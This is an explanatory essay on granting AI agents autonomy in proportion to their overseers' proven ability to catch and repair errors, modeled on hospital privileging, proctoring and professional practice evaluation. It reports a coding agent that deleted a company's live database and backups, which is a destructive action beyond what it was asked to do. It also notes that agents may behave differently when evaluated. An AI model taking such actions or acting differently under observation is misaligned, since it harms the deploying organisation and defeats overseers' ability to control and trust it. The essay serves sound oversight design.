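# Granting AI agents autonomy in proportion to the overseer's demonstrated competence

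## What does it mean to match an AI agent's autonomy to its overseer's competence?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, such as running commands or sending payments. An organisation that uses one has to decide which actions the agent may take and how often a person must step in. It can consider how well the agent has behaved so far, how much harm an action could do, and how competent the agent's overseers are. Matching an agent's autonomy to its overseer's competence means letting the agent act alone only where the people in charge of it have shown that they can notice a harmful action, stop it in time and repair the damage.

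The idea is modeled on privileging, a hospital's decision about which procedures a particular clinician may perform there. The hospital permits a procedure only after checking the clinician's training and observing early cases, and it can withdraw the permission.

### Agents, permissions and autonomy

An AI agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it finishes or needs a person. In one example, Anthropic's model Claude files receipts after a business trip. It reads each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, and submits the claim through the company's expense system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy before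 trying again. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, notes that there is no consensus on what an agent is, though most accounts include some independent planning and action over several steps. The authority published the framework in January and revised it in May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

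A permission lets an agent take a specific kind of action on a specific system. Reading a customer's address and changing it are separate permissions. Anthropic's apps let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so someone can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends. The system matters as much as the action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) assesses each deployment separately because an agent in a sealed-off test environment with a read-only login poses a different risk from the same product with a login to a business's live systems.

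Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person's involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that this is a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. A very capable agent can still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, but they count it as highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with nobody checking it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates autonomy from permission, since an organisation may permit an action and still restrict how independently the agent carries it out.

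### The developer, the deploying organisation and the overseer

The developer is the company that makes and supplies the AI model or agent. The deploying organisation is the company, hospital or agency that uses the agent on its own systems. IMDA's version of the supply chain also includes firms that sell platforms for building agents and firms that supply the tools agents use. But the developer and the deploying organisation matter most here, because the developer shapes what an overseer can see and control, and the deploying organisation decides who oversees the agent and how much time they get.

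The overseer is the group of people in the deploying organisation who watch the agent and can stop or correct it, together with the tools they use. Those tools may include an automated monitor, which is software, often an AI model, that reviews the agent's actions and can block them. The overseer need not be the agent's user, which Feng and colleagues define as the person or AI agent that makes the initial request. At a bank, for example, a clerk might ask an agent to correct an address, while an engineer who has never given the agent a request can shut it down.

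*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing how well agents did ordinary lab tasks. It divides effective oversight into four components: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. The speed and volume of an agent's decisions also matter, because oversight depends on whether the reviewer can keep up with them and understand them (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

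Oversight capacity is the deploying organisation's proven ability to notice an agent's harmful actions, stop them in time and repair the damage. The ability has to be proven because an organisation can be accountable for an agent without being able to control it. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators think the organisation that deploys an agent should be responsible for it, but that practitioners in the study found it hard to keep human oversight over every agent and its decisions.

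### Five roles for the user

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation for cars are a well-known descendant. Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents has five levels, each named after the user's role. They illustrate the levels using the same agent, tools and request each time. The user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

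| Role of the user | How they divide the work | Example action |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent helps on demand | The user opens a search engine and the agent suggests queries |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits, keeping the data analysis and handing over the reading |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent asks which areas of the literature to explore more deeply |
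| Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step | The agent asks for the access key to an analysis tool |
| Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read its logs or shut it off | The agent delivers a finished report without asking anything |

The overseer's control drops quickly further down the table. A collaborator can take the work back, but a consultant may only be able to pause the agent and request changes. An observer has only the logs and an emergency off switch. ARC adopts the full scale, and IMDA uses a four-step version in which an agent might need approval only for critical steps such as deleting a database.

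The scale describes how much a person takes part, but not how well they do it. Someone who reads every request carefully and someone who clicks "yes" to all of them both count as approvers. One of the open questions Feng and colleagues list is how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping".

### A payments company, in two versions

Suppose a payments company uses an agent to correct errors in customer records, such as a misspelt name or a bank account number that no longer works. At present the agent prepares each change and an employee approves it. The company wants to drop the approval step and give the agent permission to change records directly in the live customer database, so that its staff go from approvers to observers.

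In one version of the company, several reviewers have trained to spot the kinds of mistake the agent tends to make and check a sample of its changes every day. Backups are kept on a separate system the agent cannot reach. The staff have rehearsed cutting off the agent's access and restoring the records, and know roughly how long this takes.

In the other version, one engineer looks after the agent on top of a full workload. The engineer receives the alerts and probably reads some of them. Nobody has ever tried to restore from the backups or written down how to shut the agent off.

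Suppose the agent misreads an instruction one night and overwrites the bank details on four thousand accounts. The company with the trained reviewers has a fair chance of finding the error in the morning's sample and restoring the old details before much money goes to the wrong accounts, while the company with the busy engineer may find out when customers call about missing money.

Something close to this happened in April 2026, when a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent had production-level access to the company's cloud provider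 and was working on live infrastructure rather than strictly in a test environment. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, though PocketOS eventually recovered its data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

Nobody reading a log at PocketOS could have stepped in within nine seconds, so an attentive observer would have made little difference. Requiring approval for deletions, or keeping backups the agent couldn't reach, might have helped a great deal. Oversight capacity therefore has to include the ability to repair damage as well as to watch for it.

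### Three grounds for autonomy

The payments company could justify dropping the approval step in three different ways.

An organization could justify giving an agent more autonomy by pointing to the agent's record, for example if employees had approved ten thousand of its changes and found almost nothing to correct. Official guidance gives this approach some support. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends scoring agents for trust and lowering the score when they behave oddly. Individual users seem to do something similar by instinct. Newcomers to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people grant it more autonomy as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software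 development but barely exist anywhere else*. That pattern is hard to interpret, because people who have spent hundreds of sessions with a tool have also had time to learn how to supervise it. A good record also has limits as evidence. The six agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour when someone is evaluating them, and Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its overseers grow complacent.

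The company could instead base the agent's autonomy on the risk of each action. IMDA lists factors that increase the potential harm, such as access to sensitive data, the ability to change data as well as read it, and changes that are hard to reverse. It also lists factors that make errors more likely, such as a complex task or exposure to outside systems. The company might therefore let the agent fix spelling by itself but keep the approval step for changes to bank details. The six agencies similarly tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before any high-impact action. But this approach sends the most dangerous requests to a human approver, so it depends on the approver being able to tell a good request from a bad one. IMDA recognises this and advises organisations to train approvers to spot common failures and to audit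 the approvers regularly.

The remaining ground is the overseer's competence. The agent and the proposed action are identical in both versions of the payments company, so a decision based on the agent's record would be the same for both. A decision based on the action's risk would be nearly the same, but whether a change is reversible depends partly on whether the company has a working backup, so a careful risk assessment already takes some of the overseer's competence into account. To tell the two versions apart properly, someone has to examine the reviewers, the backups and the shutdown procedure.

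Existing guidance partly covers this. The six agencies call strong governance, rigorous monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", and Passi and Singh want organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. *AI-GRACE* (2026) asks for demonstrated technical support, legal and contractual permission, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk, and treats none of these as proof of the others. Competence can also fade, because people maintain the judgement that oversight requires by practising the work they have handed to the AI, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out. A company's reviewers may therefore be less competent now than when they passed a test two years ago.

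### The oversight gate and who could hold it

An oversight gate turns this kind of advice into a rule that withholds a permission from an agent until the deploying organisation has shown a stated oversight capacity. For the payments company, the gate might bar agents from changing live customer records without approval until the company has shown, in a test, that its staff can notice bad changes, cut off the agent within a set time and restore the records. The company with the trained reviewers could try to pass the test, while the company with one busy engineer would have to keep approving each change or hire and train reviewers.

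A gate does not replace the other two grounds. A company with excellent reviewers still should not entrust its database to an agent that corrupts one record in five. *AI-GRACE* adds that an organisation may authorise less autonomy than it could technically support.

Three parties could apply a gate. A developer could apply one to its customers by locking the setting that removes approvals until a customer passes the test. The developer knows its agent well but knows little about the customer's staffing, and it loses business whenever it refuses. An organisation could apply a gate to its own teams, with senior managers or a security department deciding which team's agents may touch live data. IMDA already makes an organisation's leaders responsible for defining permitted uses and limits on data access, so this version would need the fewest new arrangements, but the organisation would be assessing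 itself. A regulator could apply a gate to both, requiring developers to lock the setting and deploying organisations to pass the test. The EU's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a gate would add a requirement to show that the oversight works. Such a gate differs from the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, which would go to developers and certify the agent's behaviour.

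This difference also means that the comparison with hospitals needs adjusting. Hospital privileging mostly tests the clinician who will perform the procedure, whereas an oversight gate tests the organisation that will have to catch and correct the agent's mistakes.

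## How does a hospital decide who may perform which procedure?

A medical licence allows a doctor to practise in a state, but it does not entitle the doctor to operate in any particular hospital there. Each US hospital decides what each of its clinicians may do, and a surgeon who wants to start performing another operation has to apply for permission.

Suppose a general surgeon at Deaconess Hospital in Evansville, Indiana, has spent ten years removing gallbladders by laparoscopy, working through small cuts with a camera and long instruments. She has never used a surgical robot but now wants to do the operation with one, steering its arms from a console near the patient. Her request falls under the hospital's *Credentialing Criteria for Robotic Assisted Surgery Privileges*. The hospital's board approved the current version in February 2023.

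### Why the hospital has to decide

US hospitals could once argue that they were not responsible for a doctor's mistakes because they supplied beds and nurses while independent doctors practised medicine. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). Dorrence Darling, an eighteen-year-old college football player, had broken his leg, and the doctor on emergency duty put it in a plaster cast. Over the following days his toes swelled, darkened and went cold. Surgeons at another hospital eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee.

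The court upheld a verdict against the hospital itself. It held that the jury could reasonably find that the hospital had too few trained nurses checking the leg and should have reviewed the doctor's treatment or made him consult a colleague. The jury could also treat the hospital's bylaws and national accreditation standards as evidence of what a careful hospital would do. Courts in many other states later recognised a similar duty.

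Federal law also gives hospitals a financial reason to check their doctors. Medicare, the insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions of participation. One of these conditions, the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *§482.12 Condition of participation* (2021), requires a hospital's governing body, usually its board of directors, to appoint clinicians after considering the recommendations of the existing medical staff. The board must ensure that the hospital selects them for their character, competence, training, experience and judgement. It may not let privileges depend solely on certification by a specialty body.

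A hospital's medical staff is the organised group of doctors and other clinicians who practise there. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 482.22 Condition of participation* (2019) requires the staff to examine candidates' credentials, appraise its members periodically, and adopt bylaws that contain criteria for privileges and a procedure for applying those criteria.

Neither condition mentions robots or sets a number of supervised operations. Hospitals decide those details themselves, within a framework that comes largely from their accreditors. The best known accreditor is the Joint Commission, a private organisation that inspects hospitals. Hospitals can use its accreditation to show that they meet the Medicare conditions. The Joint Commission introduced its two main checks on performance, focused evaluation and ongoing evaluation, in 2007 and 2008. Before then, hospitals mostly reviewed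 a clinician's performance at reappointment, every two years.

### Checking the surgeon's record

The hospital starts with credentialing, which means checking that a clinician's licence, training and history are as claimed. In its 2026 hospital requirements, the Joint Commission tells hospitals to check the applicant's photo identification and to verify licence, relevant training and current competence in writing, from the original source where feasible. For example, a hospital would confirm a surgeon's licence with the state licensing board, directly or through an agency, rather than rely on the surgeon's photocopy.

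The surgeon has worked at Deaconess for ten years, but the hospital must verify her licence again, as any hospital must whenever it renews or revises a clinician's privileges. She must also state that no health problem would affect her ability to operate, and the hospital looks her up in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions.

The hospital also asks her peers for their opinions. They must come from the same profession and know her work personally, and they comment on her medical knowledge, technical skill, clinical judgement, communication and professionalism. A surgeon with a good ten-year record will probably do well here, but all of this evidence is about her work without a robot.

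### The written criteria

Deaconess requires applicants for robotic privileges to hold a medical degree and to be board certified or board eligible in a surgical field. They must already hold unrestricted privileges for the same operation without the robot and for laparoscopic surgery in their specialty. The robotic privilege therefore adds a technique to operations they may already perform.

A surgeon who already has robotic privileges at another hospital can submit a log of at least 20 operations she performed as the main surgeon at the console in the past two years. A surgeon who learned the technique during specialist training needs the same log and a letter from the director of the training programme.

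As a beginner she has more to do:

- complete the manufacturer's computer tutorial;
- show proficiency on every module of the robotic simulator, if one is available;
- spend four hours practising with the robot on inanimate training aids;
- assist at the patient's bedside in at least two robotic operations;
- perform three operations as the main surgeon while a proctor supervises.

The privilege then covers every make of laparoscopic robot, so she will not have to repeat the process if Deaconess buys a different one. The hospital must also establish that it has the space, equipment, staff and money to support the privilege.

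### The recommendation and the decision

Other doctors assess the application, and the hospital's board decides whether to approve it. University of Kansas Hospital's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation for Granting Privileges (FPPE)* (2020) describes a typical process. The chief of the clinical service recommends the privilege and a plan for observing the newcomer. A credentials committee reviews the recommendation and passes it to the medical staff's executive committee, which sends its own recommendation to the board.

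The board has the final say because it is legally responsible for how the hospital runs. Its members are often not clinicians, so they depend heavily on what the doctors tell them.

A hospital can also grant privileges more quickly. Its board may delegate straightforward cases to a committee of at least two voting board members, unless the application is incomplete or the executive committee has recommended refusal or limits. While an application is pending, the chief executive can grant temporary privileges for up to 120 days on the advice of the medical staff's president.

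The surgeon cannot perform three observed operations without permission to operate, and the hospital does not want to give her full permission until she has performed them. Hospitals solve this by first granting a conditional privilege. Fairview Health Services' *Proctoring Policy* (2026), which applies at several Minnesota hospitals, has the clearest version. The board first approves a provisional privilege "with proctoring". After the observed cases, a committee reads the proctor's evaluation and may recommend the full privilege. The surgeon cannot operate without the proctor until she receives that second approval.

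### The first cases, with a proctor in the room

In proctoring, a qualified colleague observes a clinician's first cases under a new privilege. Fairview requires applicants to have learned the technique already, so the proctor judges whether they can do it rather than training them. Fairview requires the proctor to be in the room for operations, but a later review of the records may be enough for care that involves no procedure.

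Hospitals disagree about how many observed cases are enough. Deaconess asks for three. Stony Brook Medicine in New York asks beginners for five in its *Criteria for Privileges in Robotic Surgery*, last revised in 2019. Saint Joseph Regional Medical Center in Indiana set the minimum at two in *Da Vinci Robotic Assisted Surgery* (2012), a policy that it kept updating and that ran until April 2024.

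| Hospital | Preparation for a beginner | Proctored cases | Review of later cases | Cases needed to keep the privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaconess Hospital | Tutorial, simulator, 4 hours of practice, 2 cases as assistant | 3 | Department chair follows outcomes | 20 in two years |
| Stony Brook Medicine | Training course, 3 cases as observer | 5 | First 5 independent cases | 10 in two years |
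| Saint Joseph Regional Medical Center | Manufacturer's course, 1 case as observer | 2 | Every case for six months | 2 in two years |

These are minimums, and a surgeon who reaches the number can still fail. At Stony Brook the proctor rates the surgeon in several categories, and one low score keeps her from operating alone. A surgeon at Saint Joseph whose work was still unsatisfactory after four proctored cases had to repeat the manufacturer's hands-on course and perform four more cases.

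Huntington Hospital's *Proctoring Protocol for Focused Professional Practice Evaluation* (2025), from California, has proctors assess how well the surgeon handled the instruments, whether the patient needed the operation and gave informed consent, and how well the surgeon recognised and managed complications.

#### Who may proctor

At Deaconess, the proctor can be a member of the medical staff with active robotic privileges, or someone the robot's manufacturer provides. A manufacturer's proctor should know the machine well, but the manufacturer gains when more surgeons use it.

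In many hospitals the surgeon has to find the proctor herself, and at Fairview she or her practice generally pays. Fairview's credentials committee must approve the proctor, so that surgeons can't just choose a friend. Huntington requires at least two proctors and normally lets the surgeon's practice partners do at most half of the proctoring.

Most of these rules test whether the proctor is a good surgeon. The American Urological Association's *Robotic Surgery (Urologic) SOP*, for example, recommends that a proctor have completed at least 50 robotic operations, 20 of them similar to the one under observation. Operating well is a somewhat different skill from noticing when someone else is about to make a mistake. Saint Joseph came closer to testing the second skill, because a steering committee had to declare a staff surgeon "competent to proctor" and the hospital kept a list of those who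 qualified.

#### Whether the proctor may step in

Deaconess lets a proctor from its own staff act as co-surgeon, so a colleague watching the gallbladder operation could take over part of it. Deaconess does not explicitly allow a manufacturer's proctor to do the same.

Other hospitals define the proctor's role differently. At Huntington, the surgeon and the proctor normally decide whether the proctor will assist. Fairview expects the proctor to give emergency care if complications arise. At the University of Kansas Hospital, the proctor is typically "an evaluator, not a consultant or mentor", and must immediately tell the service chief or another hospital authority about any concern that harm is imminent. The Kansas policy has no rule on whether the proctor may take over the operation, and a report to the service chief may come too late for a patient who is bleeding.

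Part of the difficulty is legal, because a proctor who takes over presumably becomes one of the patient's doctors and may share the liability. The urologists' association suggests that hospitals consider giving proctors temporary privileges so that they can assist if needed, and that patients consent to the proctor's presence and responsibility. *Clinical Proctoring*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, recommends that the hospital promise in writing to indemnify the physician under observation when a proctor has to intervene.

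### Focused evaluation

The proctored operations are usually part of a focused evaluation, the period of close review that the Joint Commission requires for every new privilege. According to The Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, the evaluation is meant to assess clinicians who lack documented evidence of performing the privilege competently at that organisation. The rule covers both newcomers and existing staff who request a new privilege, and it allows "no exemption based on board certification, documented experience, or reputation."

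Under Stony Brook's criteria, a surgeon who has performed at least ten robotic operations in the past year needs no proctored cases, but the hospital still reviews the first five robotic operations that the surgeon performs independently.

Some local rules are harder to reconcile with the Joint Commission's wording. Huntington may waive focused evaluation for clinicians who have completed proctoring at an affiliated institution, if the department chair and two committees agree. It may also waive it for board-certified clinicians who completed proctoring while previously on its medical staff. Unless Huntington evaluates these clinicians another way, the waivers look like exemptions based on experience.

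A hospital must design the evaluation in advance and apply it consistently. The design has to cover the criteria for judging performance, how to draw up a monitoring plan for the particular privilege, how to decide the length of the evaluation, and when to bring in an outside reviewer. The hospital can observe the work directly, read patient records, talk to nurses and surgical assistants, and count infections or days in hospital. The Joint Commission advises using both numbers and qualitative judgements, because a count may show that a document exists but not whether its contents are any good.

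The evaluation starts on the day the privilege takes effect, even if the board has not voted yet. In the Joint Commission's example, a clinician receives temporary privileges on 1 July and the board does not meet until 15 September. The evaluation starts on 1 July because the clinician can treat patients from then on.

#### Local data and clinicians with few cases

The evidence must include work that the clinician did at the organisation granting the privilege. Two hospitals that share a Medicare certification number count as one organisation for this purpose. If hospitals in the same group have separate numbers, each may use the others' data only to supplement its own.

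This is awkward for clinicians who rarely work at a hospital, such as a surgeon who covers an occasional weekend and might perform two relevant operations there in a year. The hospital may add data from another Medicare-certified organisation where the surgeon holds the same privileges, after checking that the data are relevant, recent and accurate. It must still have a process for collecting its own data.

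A surgeon who performs too few operations to complete the evaluation can lose the privilege even if she has done nothing wrong. At Fairview she must either resign it or ask for more time, explaining what happened and how she plans to finish. At Huntington the privilege expires automatically if she fails to arrange the required cases in time, although the hospital can grant an extension if the reasons were beyond her control.

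### Ongoing evaluation

If the surgeon at Deaconess performs her three observed operations well and receives the full privilege, the hospital moves her to ongoing evaluation, in which it continually collects performance data on every clinician who holds privileges. Each department chooses which data to collect, and the medical staff approves the choice.

Much of the data used in an ongoing evaluation resembles the data used in a focused one. The Joint Commission's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)* lists infection rates after procedures, trends in length of stay, patient complaints, breaches of the code of conduct and periodic reviews of patient records. When data concern the quality of an operation or a treatment decision, someone with essentially the same qualifications as the practitioner should review them. The medical staff decides how often to collect the data but must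 review them at least every 12 months.

Suppose that in her second year, the surgeon's robotic surgery patients develop infections about twice as often as her colleagues' patients. She has done only a couple of dozen operations, so this could easily be chance, or she may have taken on sicker patients. The reviewers might conclude that the figures need no action, or they might find a performance problem, in which case the hospital opens a new focused evaluation.

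The second evaluation can be stricter than the one for a new privilege. When Fairview orders proctoring because of a concern, its committees choose the proctor and decide how much the proctor will observe and for how long. Deaconess may require more proctored cases or remedial training before the surgeon performs any more robotic operations. Depending on the results, the hospital can continue, limit or revoke the privilege, and a practitioner who receives an adverse decision has rights to a hearing and an appeal.

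The Joint Commission also allows a single incident, not just a trend, to trigger a review. At Saint Joseph, a robotic case led to immediate review if the patient died, needed another operation, had to move to another hospital, or had their abdomen inflated with gas for more than five hours. An overly long operation can be a sign of difficulty even when the patient recovers well.

### Reappraisal every two or three years

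Privileges also expire unless the hospital renews them. The Medicare condition requires only that appraisals take place "periodically". Where state law sets no interval, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, recommends an appraisal at least every 24 months. The medical staff should assess the clinician's competence for each task or activity the privileges cover, and the board then decides whether to continue, change or end the privileges.

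The Joint Commission used to require hospitals to reappraise practitioners every two years. Since 19 February 2023, it has allowed up to three years unless the law requires a shorter interval, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Law May Limit Hospitals' Ability*. California still requires hospitals to re-evaluate practitioners at least every two years, though its health department can grant some flexibility, as the National Law Review's *Title 22 is Governing Law in California* explains.

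Meldi and Ford (2023), in *Revised EP for Licensed Practitioner Evaluations*, argue for reappointing practitioners every three years. Reappointment can often take six months and costs an estimated $600 to $800 per applicant, and much of the work repeats what staff already do for ongoing evaluation. Both writers work with the association that represents the staff who process these applications, so they know the burden well but have an interest in reducing it. The longer interval is reasonable if the hospital reviews its ongoing evaluation data properly; otherwise, a decline in a surgeon's work could go unnoticed for an extra year.

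At Deaconess, renewal depends partly on how many robotic operations the surgeon has done. She needs at least 20 as the main operator in two years, counting verified cases from other hospitals. If she falls short but has done at least three, a proctor must observe one operation and confirm in writing that it was satisfactory. With fewer than three, she has to start again as a beginner. A letter from another robotic surgeon vouching for her skill cannot make up for missing cases.

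### What changed in January 2026

The Joint Commission rewrote its hospital manual, effective 1 January 2026, to reduce the burden on hospitals and to show more clearly which requirements come from Medicare and which go beyond it. *Joint Commission Update 2026*, by Vargas, one of the commission's associate directors, reports a cut from 1,551 requirements to 774. That is a reduction of 777, but the National Quality Forum's press release, *Joint Commission Launches a Transformative Approach to Healthcare Accreditation*, gives the number removed as 714.

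The revised standards keep the evaluation rules. The Joint Commission's *Critical Access Hospital and Hospital Requirements Streamlined to Reduce Burden* (2025) describes the revisions as substantial but adds that "no new concepts have been introduced." Focused evaluation moved from standard MS.08.01.01 to MS.18.02.01, and ongoing evaluation from MS.08.01.03 to MS.18.02.03. Every new privilege still requires a focused evaluation, and Vargas repeats that no one is exempt because of board certification, experience or reputation.

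## How well does hospital privileging work?

Privileging can protect patients only if some clinicians perform a procedure noticeably worse than others and the hospital's checks identify them. Researchers have good evidence that surgeons differ in skill, but much less evidence that hospitals identify the less skilled ones.

### How much surgeons differ

The best-known evidence comes from weight-loss surgery in Michigan. *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) compared ratings of 20 surgeons' skill with complication rates among 10,343 patients, adjusting for differences in the patients' risk. Each surgeon submitted one video of themselves performing a laparoscopic gastric bypass, which makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the gut. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose work they were watching, rated each video from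 1 to 5.

Surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5% had complications and 0.26% died, compared with 5.2% and 0.05% for the highest-rated quarter. The low-rated surgeons took 137 minutes per operation, compared with 98 for the high-rated surgeons, and their patients were about twice as likely to need another operation.

One video from each surgeon revealed this gap, even though the surgeons chose the videos themselves and presumably did not send their worst work. They were also volunteers, as UTMB, a Texas medical school, points out, and the weakest surgeons in the state may not have taken part. However, each quarter contained only five surgeons, and part of the gap may come from the hospitals they worked in. AHRQ PSNet's *Safety culture and complications after bariatric surgery* summarises a study of 22 Michigan hospitals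 in which complication rates tended to be highest where nurses thought teamwork and coordination were poor.

Later studies mostly support the link between skill and complications:

- Mackenzie and colleagues had assessors pass or fail surgeons on two videos of bowel operations. Complications followed 8.7% of operations in the pass group and 25% in the fail group, according to the review *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*.
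- In 61 stomach removals, a low skill score went with about six times the odds of a major short-term complication, according to *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology*. With so few patients, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.6 to 26.
- *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* links higher skill in robotic kidney surgery to less blood loss, shorter stays and fewer readmissions, although skill at some steps of the operation had no clear link to some outcomes.

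A surgeon who is good at one operation may have no advantage in another. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* reports how 20 surgeons, rated by peers on gastric bypass, performed in sleeve gastrectomy, which removes part of the stomach without rerouting the gut. The top-rated surgeons had a complication rate of 5.7% and the bottom-rated 5.5%. The sleeve operation may demand less skill or a different skill. Either explanation gives hospitals good reason to grant privileges one procedure at a time.

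Skill also seems to matter more for some outcomes than for others. The same review of video tools lists a 2016 study by Scally and colleagues, who followed 3,631 gastric bypass patients and found that those with more skilful surgeons did no better in weight loss or in recovery from related illnesses.

### Caseload and credentials

A hospital can count a surgeon's operations far more easily than it can judge how well they were done. *Which surgeon demographic factors influence postoperative complication rates after total knee arthroplasty* compares 660 surgeons who replaced knees at top-ranked US orthopaedic hospitals. Surgeons with 100 or fewer cases had about two and a half times the odds of a raised complication rate, after adjustment for other surgeon and hospital characteristics. Surgeons aged 42 or under had about three times the odds.

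Specialist fellowship training, the type of medical degree and the reputation of the residency programme did not significantly predict a surgeon's complications. Credentialing confirms that a surgeon's training is genuine, but among properly trained surgeons, a hospital may learn little about who operates best from these details on their CVs.

The complication rates of these knee surgeons differed fairly little. The average was 2.24%, and a typical surgeon was within half a percentage point of it. All of them worked at leading teaching hospitals, which had probably turned away weaker candidates. A comparison like this also can't show that practice makes surgeons safer, since good surgeons may attract more patients.

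The caseload of the whole hospital may matter too. *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety* (2026) reports fewer serious complications at busier British hospitals, but its data cannot separate the effect of surgeons' expertise from that of the quality of care before and after the operation. It also cites research by Altieri and colleagues that found proficiency in laparoscopic gastric bypass requires 50 operations a year. Robotic surgery is a different skill, but the hospital minimums of 2 to 20 operations in two years look low by comparison.

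### Whether colleagues can judge each other

No published study appears to have tested whether focused or ongoing evaluation improves patient outcomes, for example by comparing hospitals that evaluate their surgeons thoroughly with hospitals that barely do. Hospitals have used both kinds of evaluation for well over a decade.

The nearest evidence concerns peer evaluation, in which doctors assess a colleague's procedures. *Peer evaluation and feedback for invasive medical procedures* (Thai, Louden and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 studies, most of them about colonoscopy and similar examinations. Assessors usually agreed with one another. Only four studies compared the ratings with another measure of quality. In three of them, better-rated doctors also found more precancerous growths; the fourth found no link. None of the 32 tested whether peer evaluation improved patient outcomes, and the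 studies of its effect on doctors' performance were not randomised.

Researchers in six studies calculated how much observation a reliable rating needs. Their estimates ranged from one assessor watching three procedures to three assessors rating seven, so Deaconess Hospital's requirement of three proctored cases is at the bottom of the range.

Assessors also need training in how to assess. Thai and colleagues describe a study by Gupta and colleagues that measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Trained assessors scored 0.32 and untrained ones 0.07, and the untrained assessors could not tell expert endoscopists from non-experts. Hospitals that choose proctors mainly for their operating skill may therefore get unreliable ratings. An oversight gate for AI agents would likewise need to test how well reviewers can review.

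People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. In another of the studies, doctors who knew a camera was recording their colonoscopies inspected the bowel for longer and more thoroughly, even though nobody gave them feedback. A proctor may likewise see a surgeon's most careful work and learn less about the surgeon's routine work six months later.

### What inspectors find in the files

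Ongoing evaluation is supposed to cover routine work, but many hospitals do it badly. The Joint Commission carried out 2,076 hospital surveys in 2025, and 973 of them (47%) produced at least one finding against the medical staff standards, according to Vargas. The most common findings were breaches of the medical staff's own bylaws and policies, often an incomplete record of a patient's history and examination. The next three were all failures of ongoing evaluation. Hospitals lacked a working process, did not collect suitable data, or did not use the data when renewing privileges.

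Many hospitals collected the same data on every clinician, such as how promptly they completed their records, how long their patients stayed and how many came back. These figures are a poor measure of a psychiatrist's judgement or how well an anaesthetist manages an airway. Other hospitals relied on a department chief's opinion or a checklist, without objective data. Inspectors found files with no evaluation, particularly for telemedicine doctors and clinicians who saw few patients. Some hospitals evaluated clinicians only at reappointment every two years, although their own policy required it every six months.

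Focused evaluation also ranked sixth and ninth in the top ten. Some hospitals had never started it for new clinicians, and others had started but not finished it. Generic forms sometimes did not cover the privileges the hospital had granted.

Clinicians working outside their privileges ranked fifth. Inspectors found doctors and nurse practitioners giving sedation or joint injections without permission, and radiologists on contract who had never gone through the hospital's privileging process. Even a well-designed evaluation doesn't help if the hospital never applies it to the clinician.

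Vargas does not give the number of hospitals behind each ranking, so the share with a failing ongoing evaluation is unknown. The inspectors checked whether hospitals followed the standards, so a hospital could overlook a dangerous surgeon and still have complete files, or might be missing a signature even though it has an excellent department chief who knows everyone's work.

### How often accreditors miss serious problems

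Inspectors can also miss problems. For years, the government tested accreditors by sending state inspectors into a sample of hospitals within 60 days of an accreditation survey. The state inspectors did not know what the accreditor had found. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) contains the latest results, which predate the pandemic.

| Period | Hospitals re-inspected | Hospitals with a serious deficiency | Hospitals where the accreditor missed one | Missed, as share of all re-inspected |
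|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% |
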